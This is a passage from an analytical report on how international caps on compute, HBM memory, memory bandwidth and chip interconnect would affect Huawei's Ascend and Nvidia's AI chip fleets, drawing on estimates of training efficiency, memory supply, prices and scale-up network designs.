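| *Beam Model Technical Report*, main training, steady | 6,144 Nvidia B300 type | 21% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, main training, average | 6,144 Nvidia B300 type | 18% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, very long texts | Nvidia B300 type | 7.7% |
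| *Mecellem Models*, 1.7 billion weights | up to 400 Nvidia H100 | 20.3–20.7% |
| *Mecellem Models*, 4 billion weights | Nvidia H100 | 18.7% |

It isn't clear from these figures which of the two runs used its chips better. Taken at face value, they contradict the view that Ascend chips get less of their peak in training, but MFU depends on how each team counts. Reflection estimates the required arithmetic at six operations per active weight per token. By that rule, the Pangu run, at 1.46 million tokens per second, performed about 57 trillion operations per second on each chip, which is 30% of the peak only if the peak is about 190 trillion. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a peak of about 353 trillion for newer Ascend hardware, which would put the Pangu run at 16%. On Reflection's terms, the true figure is probably between 16% and 30%, since the older chip may well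 have a lower peak and Huawei may count operations that the simpler rule leaves out.

The Pangu run was also a favourable case, because Huawei's engineers simulated about 10,000 model designs and chose one that suited their own chips. Among outside customers, DeepSeek gave up its attempt to train on Ascend, as described above, but China Telecom trained a model of more than a trillion weights on 8,192 Ascend devices (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE*). Several Huawei engineers are among that report's co-authors. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes two projects that moved from Nvidia to Ascend for running models rather than training them. Both met many failures and needed many workarounds because of Huawei's chips and software, not the models. Ascend users without Huawei's help probably get less out of each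 H100e, but the published training results don't support any particular discount.

Any discount would also go out of date quickly. The Pangu team's software changes alone raised MFU by 59%. Sun and colleagues at Huawei and Zhejiang University have since cut the time per training step on 128 Ascend dies by 25.5% compared with a widely used training program, which allows about a third more training on the same hardware. Nvidia's customers can also gain from better software. Reflection shortened its training steps by 10% by replacing a single routine that interfered with communication.

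Reliability also affects how much training a country can do under a throughput cap. Reflection's main training run lasted 21.9 days, but only 77% of that time went into steps that it kept. The rest went mostly to failures, restarts and other uses of the machines. With an average MFU of 18%, the run therefore put about 14% of the chips' peak throughput into steps that it kept. Reflection also assigned only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack to the run and kept the others as spares, which did less urgent work. A throughput cap would count all 72, so a country with less reliable machines would use more of its allowance on spares.

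### Slow arithmetic, fast memory

A throughput cap can favour the Ascend fleet for generating text, because this work is memory-bound and a chip can lose much of its arithmetic throughput and still do it well. The best-known example is Nvidia's H20, which has far less arithmetic throughput than the H100 because of American export limits. Nvidia kept its memory fast, so it remained a strong chip for generating text.

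The Ascend 950DT, with half the arithmetic throughput of an H100 and roughly the same memory bandwidth, has a similar balance, though for different reasons. Under a throughput cap, a country could hold two of them for every H100 it gave up and, in theory, generate text about twice as fast.

The Ascend fleet's advantage in memory bandwidth is larger against Nvidia's current chips. Under a cap of one million H100e by the 8-bit count, a fleet of 950DTs would have 7.9 million terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a fleet of B300s would have 3.5 million. That is an advantage of 125%, up from 28% with the older systems compared earlier. Counting at 4 bits would widen it further, because fewer B300s would fit under the cap.

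China can't use much of this advantage yet. Half of Huawei's 2026 output is the 950PR, which has slower memory, and a fleet of 950PRs would have slightly less bandwidth than the B300 fleet. But if only arithmetic throughput were capped, both countries would have a reason to build chips with modest arithmetic throughput and very fast memory.

### Thresholds in published proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten review eight proposals, two of which set an absolute limit in operations per second. Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10^19 and Aguirre at 10^20, and each proposal also requires a licence at one hundredth of its limit. A third proposal instead requires monitoring above 16 H100s. These thresholds are meant for a single facility or group of chips, so a country could stay below them and still own a very large fleet.

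Each H100 has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations per second equals about 101,000 H100e, and the limit of 10^19 equals about 10,000. Reflection's 6,144 chips have a combined 16-bit peak of 1.4 × 10^19, which is above the lower limit and far below the higher one.

A limit in plain operations per second is even more sensitive to the number format than one in TPP, because it isn't adjusted for the higher speed of shorter numbers. Reaching 10^20 operations per second would take 44,000 B300s at 16 bits but only 7,400 at 4 bits. With Rubin, the figures are 25,000 and 2,900. Huawei's planned system of 8,192 Ascend 950 chips would be just within the limit of 10^19 at 8 bits and well over it at 4 bits.

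Converting the limit into TPP would remove most of this ambiguity. At 16 bits, 10^20 operations per second is a TPP of 1.6 billion. That would allow 200,000 Ascend 950DTs whether inspectors counted at 8 bits or at 4, and between 30,000 and 44,000 B300s, depending on which precision they used.

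## Caps on memory

A cap on memory would limit something that neither H100e nor TPP measures. The agreement could count gigabytes of HBM, gigabytes of any memory attached to an AI chip, or memory bandwidth. The choice matters most for Huawei, because half the chips it is making in 2026 probably don't use HBM.

### What each definition would count

Huawei says both versions of the Ascend 950 use its own HBM, which it calls HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950PR has the same 128 gigabytes of memory as the older 910C but only half the bandwidth. Huawei was also already mass-producing the 950PR in early 2026, when Chinese factories made plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM. This is good circumstantial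 evidence, but Huawei hasn't said who makes the memory or how, and it could also be a custom design between the two types.

The table applies the three definitions to Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. It treats the 950PR's memory as non-HBM and assumes every 950DT is the 96-gigabyte variant, though Huawei also lists a 144-gigabyte one. One petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes.

| | Chips | H100e | HBM | Any memory | Bandwidth |
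|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.38 million | 0 | 96 PB | 1.2 million TB/s |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.16 million | 31 PB | 31 PB | 1.3 million TB/s |
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.34 million | 55 PB | 55 PB | 1.4 million TB/s |
| Total | 1.5 million | 0.88 million | 86 PB | 182 PB | 3.9 million TB/s |

A cap on HBM alone would miss 43% of the computing power Huawei adds this year. It would also make Huawei's use of memory look almost as efficient as Nvidia's. Huawei gets about 10,200 H100e per petabyte if only HBM is counted, against roughly 14,000 for Nvidia, but 4,800 if all memory is counted.

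The United States could use the same loophole. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 uses GDDR7, a type of graphics memory, and has about the same 4-bit speed and bandwidth as the 950PR. Under an HBM-only cap, both countries could process prompts on chips like these and save their HBM for writing answers. Huawei already divides the work this way between its two versions. However, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, consider GDDR and LPDDR unsuitable for running leading models at scale or for the reinforcement learning now used to train them. Huawei's roadmap through 2029 shows no further chips with slow memory, although a severe enough shortage could change that.

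Negotiators could avoid arguing over names by defining HBM by its speed relative to its capacity. The 950PR can read 12.5 gigabytes per second for each gigabyte it holds, the 910C 25, and the 950DT either 28 or 42, depending on the variant. A threshold of 20 would separate the 950PR from the other two today, but it would also give both countries a reason to design memory that falls just below 20.

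The agreement would also have to specify the stage of production at which inspectors count memory. If they counted silicon wafers entering the factory, China would use up far more of its allowance for each gigabyte in a working chip, because its factories waste more. If they counted only finished chips, a country could stockpile loose memory stacks outside the cap, and Chinese firms have already stockpiled millions.

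### Why Huawei is short of HBM

Huawei's supply of logic dies could support far more chips than Chinese-made HBM could. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei could make over 5 million 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough HBM. They expected Chinese-made HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000.

Foreign memory has filled much of the gap so far. Before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024, Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. At 16 gigabytes each, that is 208 petabytes. Epoch AI assumes 80% went to Huawei, or 166 petabytes. The chips Huawei built in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 petabytes, including the memory lost when a fifth of the packages failed. The remaining 45 petabytes would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for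 another 150,000 and brings the total to the 430,000 in the table. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year.

China's own HBM comes mainly from CXMT, its largest memory maker. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. The rest went to ordinary DRAM, the memory used in phones and computers. CXMT has a commercial reason to favor ordinary DRAM, since a wafer of it yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a higher margin. CXMT doesn't mention HBM in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect government pressure to push CXMT's HBM production up sharply in 2027 and 2028.

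CXMT also loses most of the HBM it starts. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of its HBM3 dies are good and that 70% of the stacks made from them work, for an overall yield of about 25%. CXMT is now moving to the newer HBM3E. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published in late October, puts its HBM3E yield at 20 to 30%, against about 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin within two months. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3.

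*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese-made HBM would support about 240,000 950DTs in 2026 therefore looks optimistic, unless Huawei has a domestic source that outsiders haven't identified.

### What the shortage does to prices

In September, Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50% more than two months earlier. The price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. The two cards use the same compute die, so the 950DT costs roughly 170,000 yuan ($25,000) more but does no more arithmetic. Some of that difference may be profit or other components, but most of it probably reflects how scarce fast memory is in China.

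Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. With the 950DT at $37,255, the B300 offers 6.3 times as much arithmetic per dollar and almost twice the bandwidth per dollar.

HBM on the grey market costs several times what buyers outside China pay, according to Reuters. *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker's figure from The Information of about $4,000 for a unit of HBM3E, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a stack of 24 or 36 gigabytes, that is between $110 and $170 per gigabyte. The four stacks in a 950DT would then cost about $16,000, more than 40% of the price of the card. The figure is a single anonymous quote, so it is weak evidence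 for the exact price, but the increase is consistent with the rise in card prices.

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will need more memory. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists it with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and says it is due in the first quarter of 2027. At the broker's price, supplying that much memory with eight 36-gigabyte stacks would cost $32,000. According to the report Stan describes, Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. If that is right, Huawei doesn't expect Chinese factories to meet its memory needs in early 2027.

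Demand for the 950DT is already high. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) mentions a reported plan by DeepSeek to install at least 160,000 of them at one site in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

### From wafers to H100e

Epoch AI models what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the stockpile, smuggled memory and the 950PR. It starts from SemiAnalysis's figures for how many wafers CXMT puts into HBM production per month at the end of each year: 5,000 in 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

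CXMT reaches a rate of 30,000 wafer starts a month only in December 2026, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. These two delays reduce the 2026 estimate to the equivalent of about 90,000 wafers, a quarter of the 360,000 that CXMT would have started at the December rate all year. In the model, Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all the output of XMC, a smaller Chinese producer that makes a tenth as much as CXMT, for a total equivalent to about 76,000 wafers.

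After losses in making the dies, stacking them and packaging the chips, Huawei ends up with about 240,000 950DTs, or three per wafer. The model uses the 96-gigabyte variant because CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-die stacks than the twelve-die stacks that the 144-gigabyte variant needs. The chips hold 23 petabytes of HBM in total. At half an H100e each, they add up to about 121,000 H100e.

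On the American side, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028, and converts it into chips in the same way. Nvidia's lead over Huawei then looks like this:

| Nvidia's lead, if Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
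| Bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

China's growing memory supply shrinks the HBM gap almost sevenfold in two years, but the overall gap only halves because Nvidia's chips improve much faster than Huawei's.

With every source of memory included, Nvidia's lead in 2026 is about 25 times, compared with nearly 200 if only Chinese-made HBM is counted. The HBM-based estimate is useful for the years after the stockpile runs out, but it leaves out the 950PR, whose memory China can probably make by itself. If it does, the 950PRs and the 240,000 950DTs together come to about 500,000 H100e without any foreign memory, and Nvidia's lead is about 46 times.

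By 2028, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e a year from Chinese HBM, about 1% of Nvidia's output. In an Epoch AI scenario where Huawei also smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply that year, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e, still only 11% of Nvidia's. At the model's price of $15 per gigabyte, the memory would cost more than $40 billion. At the price the Shenzhen broker quoted, it would cost over $300 billion, so smuggling on that scale seems out of the question.

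### What an equal HBM cap would do

Suppose both countries accepted the same limit on how much HBM their fleets could add in a year. Because the limit is annual, we can use production figures directly. Huawei gets about 5,260 H100e per petabyte of HBM with the 950DT, while Nvidia gets about 14,200, or 2.7 times as much. The results below are for 2026 and again assume that Huawei uses only Chinese-made HBM.

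| HBM each fleet may add in a year | Ascend fleet adds | Nvidia fleet adds | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 121,000 H100e | 23 million H100e | 190 times |
| 1,000 PB | 121,000 H100e | 14 million H100e | 117 times |
| 100 PB | 121,000 H100e | 1.4 million H100e | 12 times |
| 10 PB | 53,000 H100e | 142,000 H100e | 2.7 times |

A memory cap anywhere between 23 petabytes, the most the Ascend fleet can get, and about 1,700, the amount Nvidia uses, would restrict only the Nvidia fleet. China could agree to a cap of 100 petabytes without giving up any chips, while the American fleet would lose 94% of its new computing power. Even with stockpiled and smuggled HBM included, Huawei's total for 2026 is 86 petabytes, which is still below that cap.

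At 10 petabytes, the HBM cap binds both fleets, and Huawei's heavier use of memory begins to put China at a disadvantage. The American fleet still loses far more computing power, because it falls from 23 million H100e to 142,000. An arithmetic cap that also left the United States with 142,000 H100e would take nothing from China, which can make only 121,000. The HBM cap would take 68,000 of those, more than half of China's new computing power.

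National totals would be higher than these company figures. Other Chinese chip designers take the rest of CXMT's HBM, so the Chinese total for 2026 would be closer to 30 petabytes. The American total would also include the HBM in Google's TPUs and other chips. Using national totals would raise the level at which a cap starts to bind but would not change the pattern.

The range in which a cap restricts only the United States will narrow. If the Ascend 960 performs like one H100 and has 288 gigabytes of HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would use about 280 petabytes and Nvidia's about 3,100. The 100-petabyte cap, which would not restrict China in 2026, would cut Huawei's 2028 output by almost two thirds, to 350,000 H100e. It would reduce Nvidia's to 3.2 million, about nine times Huawei's.

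Epoch AI also sketches an optimistic case for China in 2030, with 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. Epoch AI assumes 384 gigabytes per chip, so this output would need 1,100 to 1,700 petabytes of HBM, and even a cap of 1,000 petabytes would bind.

How much a low cap would hurt China depends on how much memory each company puts in its chips, and the ninefold figure depends heavily on Rubin Ultra, an Nvidia chip due in 2028 whose design isn't settled. Epoch AI assumes it will have 256 gigabytes. Early reports put it at a terabyte, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is scarce. With a terabyte, Rubin Ultra would have only about 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte as the Ascend 960, the same lead as in 2026. With 192 gigabytes, it would have about 14 times as much.

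An HBM cap would push Nvidia toward the version with less memory. Huawei could do the same if SMIC had enough logic dies to spare, but it currently plans to increase memory faster than computing power. The 960DT has three times the memory of the 96-gigabyte 950DT and twice the computing power, so Huawei will get a third less computing power from each gigabyte. A chip with less memory can also hold less of a model and serve fewer long conversations at once, which H100e doesn't measure.

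### Capping bandwidth instead

Nvidia has a much smaller lead over Huawei in total memory bandwidth (71 times in 2026 and 32 times in 2028) than in total computing power (nearly 200 times and about 100 times). Dividing the computing lead by the bandwidth lead shows that if both countries reached an equal cap on bandwidth, Nvidia would have about 2.8 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 3.1 times as much in 2028. Under an equal cap on gigabytes of memory, it would have 2.7 times as much in 2026 and 9 times as much in 2028.

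For China, then, the choice between the two hardly matters this year but will matter a lot by 2028. Nvidia is making its memory much faster without adding much capacity. Bandwidth rises from 8 terabytes per second on Blackwell to 22 on Rubin, and Epoch AI expects about 31 on Rubin Ultra. A cap on gigabytes wouldn't count any of that improvement.

A bandwidth cap would also come closest to making the two countries equal at generating text, because memory bandwidth usually limits its speed. In 2028, an equal cap on memory capacity would leave the Nvidia fleet with 2.9 times the bandwidth of the Ascend fleet. An equal bandwidth cap would remove that lead, though differences in software would remain.

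Both sides could adapt to a bandwidth cap by building chips with slower memory. Under a cap of one million terabytes per second, Huawei could run either 250,000 950DTs (126,000 H100e) or 625,000 950PRs (316,000 H100e), while Nvidia could run 125,000 B300s (284,000 H100e). The 950PR would therefore give China slightly more arithmetic than the B300 would give the United States, and a cap that covered only HBM would probably miss the 950PR. Rubin would put Nvidia ahead again, at about 400,000 H100e. A country that cared mostly about training or reading prompts would choose the slower memory, but this wouldn't help it write answers, because that work is limited by total bandwidth.

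Huawei is also developing its own faster memory. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026) describes a paper that Huawei will present in February 2027 at ISSCC, a major conference on chip design. The paper's title mentions a custom HBM with 4,096 data connections, built-in memory controllers and five bonded layers of wafers. *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026) reports that 4,096 connections is twice the number in HBM4, the latest standard.

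Bandwidth is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each. At the same conference, Samsung will present a 48-gigabyte stack that runs at 17 gigabits per second per connection. If it has the same 2,048 connections as HBM4, one stack delivers about 4.4 terabytes per second, more than all four stacks in a 950DT. With 4,096 connections, a Huawei stack could match that bandwidth at half the speed per connection. This would suit a company that has to rely on less advanced memory. Wang and colleagues expect custom HBM to let Huawei and CXMT close their bandwidth gap.

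It isn't clear how soon that could happen. ISSCC accepts only designs that researchers have built and measured (李, 2026, *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*), but a working sample doesn't mean that anyone can manufacture the design in volume. 王 says there is no known link between this design and the memory planned for Ascend chips. Bonding whole wafers with few defects is also hard, and defects are already CXMT's main problem with ordinary HBM.

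If the design does reach Ascend chips, the choice of cap will matter more. The extra connections could raise China's bandwidth without using more of its allowance under a cap on gigabytes, whereas a cap on bandwidth would count them in full. Huawei's longer-term idea of bonding memory directly above or below the logic would make either cap harder to check. Inspectors could no longer count separate stacks beside the processor and would have to rely more on Huawei's own specifications.

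## Caps on interconnect

An agreement could limit how fast AI chips exchange data by capping the bandwidth of each chip's links, the number of chips in a scale-up domain, the total bandwidth of all of a country's chips, or the number of optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light for longer cables. A cap on each chip's bandwidth would mostly restrict Nvidia, while a cap on domain size or optical modules would mostly restrict Huawei. But Google builds the largest domains, so a cap on domain size would restrict both countries.

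The table compares the main designs. Link speeds are one-way figures from Epoch AI, and the fourth column is the number of chips times each chip's H100e.

| System | Chips per domain | Link per chip | H100e per domain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | 303 | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950, smaller version | 1,024 | 1.0 TB/s | 520 | In commercial use |
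| Huawei Atlas 950, full version | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | 4,100 | Planned for late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960E | 4,096 | – | 4,000 | Planned for 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (B300) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | 160 | Shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | 640 | Entering production |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 TB/s | – | Planned for 2028 |
| Google TPU v7 pod | 9,216 | – | 21,000 | In use |

An Nvidia Rubin rack with 72 chips has more computing power than a Huawei Atlas 950 with 1,024, although Huawei's domains are much larger by chip count.

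### How the designs work

Nvidia's non-blocking network connects the 72 chips in a rack through switches and copper cables. Copper only works over short distances, so the planned 576-chip system adds optical links between racks. Epoch AI expects that the generation after that could connect 1,152 chips across eight racks.

CloudMatrix 384 also lets every chip send at full speed, but it spans 16 racks. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a paper by Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, describes the design. The system has 48 nodes, each with eight Ascend 910C chips and seven switch chips. Each 910C contains two dies, and each die has seven links that together carry 196 gigabytes per second. The 16 dies in a node therefore have 112 links to the node's switches. Those switches have another 112 links to second-level switches in separate racks, so all the chips in a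 node can send data out of it at full speed simultaneously. Each second-level switch chip has 48 ports, one for each node. Bandwidth between nodes is less than 3% below bandwidth within a node, and the extra delay is under a microsecond.

Doing the same for thousands of chips would take a huge number of switches and optical cables. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Huawei's cheaper design for larger systems, which relies on direct cables between chips. Connecting every chip in a group of 64 to every other would take 63 cables per chip. UB-Mesh arranges the chips in an eight-by-eight grid and connects each only to the others in its row and column, so each chip needs 14 cables and data passes through at most one other chip on the way. The design repeats this pattern between racks and between groups of racks, with less bandwidth at longer distances.

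This works because most training traffic is local. Liao and colleagues analysed the traffic of a 2-trillion-weight Huawei model. About 97% of it came from splitting layers and long texts across chips, and splitting layers usually involves only 8 to 64 neighbouring chips. Combining results from separate copies of the model, which usually requires long-distance links, produced about 1%. In their experiments, training performance was at most 7% lower than on a non-blocking network.

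### What a large pod can deliver

Each Ascend 950 can send 1 TB/s into the network (its injection bandwidth), but it may not be able to send data that fast across the whole system. Huawei hasn't published how much of that bandwidth a chip in the 8,192-chip version can use for traffic leaving its group of 1,024. If the limit were 0.1 TB/s, a figure invented for illustration, half the system could send at most 410 TB/s to the other half, although those chips' combined injection bandwidth is about 4,100 TB/s. Under the same limit, if every chip sent data evenly to all the others, each could sustain only about 0.11 TB/s in total, because seven eighths of its traffic would have to leave the group.

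In this example, a cap on injection bandwidth would therefore count the large Huawei system at up to nine times what it delivers. A cap on bisection bandwidth would avoid this overcount.

A cap on bisection bandwidth would also treat Google's pods more fairly. Google connects its TPUs in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip links to six neighbours and the edges wrap around. A torus of 16 by 24 by 24 has 9,216 chips. A cut through the middle crosses 768 links, while the 4,608 chips in each half have a total of 27,648 link ends, so the bisection bandwidth is only one thirty-sixth of the injection bandwidth.

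Bisection bandwidth still depends on the size of the system. CloudMatrix 384 has about 75 TB/s and the Blackwell rack has 32 TB/s, although each Huawei chip sends data at less than half the speed of a Blackwell chip. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) offers a helpful definition of a domain's effective scale as the number of chips over which the network can sustain the required bandwidth and keep delays within bounds. If an agreement set the required bandwidth at 0.3 TB/s, the Blackwell rack would count as 72 chips and CloudMatrix as 384. The Atlas 950 could count as anything from 64 chips, a single rack, to all 8,192.

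To check compliance with an interconnect cap, inspectors would need the wiring plans or a test in which all the chips send data at once. Either would reveal more about a country's machines than a list of chips does. The test result would also depend on software, so an owner could deliberately lower it.

### Planned and delivered domains

Huawei's plans have been much larger than its products. In September 2025, it announced the Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips, and the Atlas 960, with 15,488 (Huawei, 2025). It calls these large scale-up domains SuperPoDs. When Huawei brought the Atlas 950 to Europe, it still advertised 8,192 chips, in 128 cabinets with another 32 for the network (Techzine, *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*). But the working machine it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*).

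In September 2026, Huawei presented the Atlas 960E, with up to 4,096 chips. In its press release, carried in newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), Huawei promises 8 quintillion 8-bit operations per second, about the same as the full Atlas 950 with half as many chips. 董 expects air-cooled systems in the third quarter of 2027 and liquid-cooled ones in the fourth. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, describes the new maximum as an increase from 1,024 chips in the previous generation and doesn't mention the full Atlas 950's 8,192. Huawei may not have given up the larger design, though, as Jin (2026), in *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD*, still gave 15,488 chips in 220 racks that same month.

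The 384-chip system is the one Huawei has sold in quantity. Huawei had already shipped more than 300 of them in 2025 (Huawei, 2025). TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that over 1,000 are in use, whereas 董 applies that figure to the Ascend 950. TechNode's version is more plausible, because a thousand Atlas 950s with 1,024 chips each would take almost all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

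A domain cap of 1,024 chips would therefore rule out much of Huawei's roadmap but probably none of the systems it has delivered so far.

### Limiting each chip's links

A limit of 1 TB/s per chip would affect Nvidia's Rubin but not Blackwell or either Ascend chip. A limit of 0.5 TB/s would affect every current chip in the table except the Ascend 910C. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, would lose half its bandwidth, a slightly larger share than Blackwell would.

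The faster chips would still be slowed more, because they produce more data to exchange. At 0.5 TB/s per chip, the Ascend 950 would have about 1 TB/s for every H100e of computing power, while the B300 would have 0.22 and Rubin 0.06. Rubin would probably spend much more of its time waiting for data.

To comply with American export rules, Nvidia has already made a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, the H800, with slower links between chips. DeepSeek runs its V3 and R1 models on H800s and has published how it does so. Both models are mixtures of experts with 671 billion weights, and at each layer they send each token to 8 of 256 experts. To generate text, DeepSeek spreads the experts over 144 chips in 18 nodes, with extra copies of some to balance the load. Every token therefore causes a lot of traffic between nodes, over links that carry only 50 gigabytes per second.

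DeepSeek hides much of the communication delay by splitting the work into two batches. While one batch travels to or from the experts, the chips do the attention calculations for the other. The models also compress the intermediate results they store for each conversation by up to 93%, which leaves less data to move if one set of chips processes the prompt and another writes the answer.

The Huawei paper compares DeepSeek's published figures with results for the H100 and CloudMatrix 384. The H100 results come from SGLang, an open-source program for running models. Speeds are in tokens per second per chip. The prompt-processing speeds for the H100 and CloudMatrix are those expected if the work were perfectly balanced across the experts.

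| | Processing prompts | Generating text | Generating text, per trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on H800, average in service | 4,026 | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek on H800, test | 7,839 | 2,325 | 1.17 |
| SGLang on H100 | 7,417 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| Huawei's software on CloudMatrix 384 | 6,688 | 1,943 | 1.29 |

In the tests, the H800 was slightly faster than the H100, despite its slower links. The two chips ran different software, so the slower links may still have reduced the H800's speed. But the result suggests that good software can make up for much of the performance lost to a cap on links.

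The H800 also shows how a badly drafted cap can be ineffective. When DeepSeek generates text, each chip exchanges data with 143 others, 136 of which are in other nodes and can be reached only over the slower network outside the node. Slowing the links inside the node therefore has little effect on this work. An agreement would have to limit all the links that leave a chip, both inside and outside the node.

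A per-chip limit would probably hurt training more than a limit of 64 chips per domain. In the traffic that Liao and colleagues analysed, the heaviest exchanges were among neighbouring chips over the fastest links. A strict per-chip limit would slow those exchanges, while the domain limit would leave many of them unaffected.

### Limiting the size of domains

How much a country would lose under a domain cap depends on what large domains are good for. They aren't necessary just to fit a model in memory. Xu and colleagues calculate the minimum number of chips as

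$$N = \left\lceil \frac{P \times b + M}{\eta \times C} \right\rceil$$

where *P* is the number of weights, *b* the bytes per weight, *M* the memory needed for other data, *C* the memory per chip and *η* the share of it that software can use, usually 0.8 to 0.9. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight and with 85% of the memory usable, the weights fit on 23 Ascend 950DTs with 144 gigabytes each. Even a model with 10 trillion weights would need only 82, though long conversations and many users would add to that.

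Large domains mainly offer speed when many chips have to exchange small pieces of data. Huawei tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 chips in a CloudMatrix, using 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate text. Those 160 chips contain 320 dies, so each die could hold a single expert instead of working through several in turn.

With 256 participants, sending tokens to the experts took 152 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 194 on the H800. Collecting the results took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 360 on the H800. Each Ascend die in CloudMatrix had almost four times the H800's peak link bandwidth, but achieved only 1.4 to 2.6 times as much. It reached 54 gigabytes per second when sending tokens and 103 when collecting results, out of a possible 196, while the H800 reached about 40 out of 50 for both.

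This faster exchange made CloudMatrix less dependent on clever scheduling. Splitting the work into two batches raised its text-generation speed by only 6 to 9%, versus the 35% SGLang's developers reported for H100 clusters. Software can therefore recover much of a large domain's advantage on a smaller one. CloudMatrix also generated 10 to 17% more text per unit of arithmetic than the two Nvidia systems in the tests. Some of this lead comes from the Ascend 910C's greater memory bandwidth per operation rather than the network.

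Two other benefits are harder to replace. Chips processed prompts up to 1.52 times as fast when they fetched stored conversation data over the fast network instead of an ordinary data-centre network. Larger systems also fit jobs of different sizes more efficiently. In Huawei's simulations, when the average job block was about 10 chips, a 384-chip system could use over 94% of its chips, while a 224-chip system stayed below 91%. A domain cap would therefore leave a few more chips idle, even if every job could run.

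Among American companies, a domain cap would restrict Google most. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) lists Google's older TPU v4 pod, with 4,096 chips, alongside Nvidia's and Huawei's systems, and Google's current pod has 9,216. A cap of 1,024 chips would ban both pods but allow Nvidia's racks and its planned 576-chip system. Nvidia would have no reason to object until it wanted to build its 1,152-chip system. The cap would also match the maximum domain size under UALink, an open standard for connecting AI chips, according to *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (2026).

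Google could comply without replacing its chips. Its optical switches connect blocks of 64 chips, so it could join 16 blocks at a time and stay at 1,024 chips. It would no longer be able to run the largest jobs on one fast network. Huawei could also divide its larger systems, since UB-Mesh already consists of racks and groups of racks.

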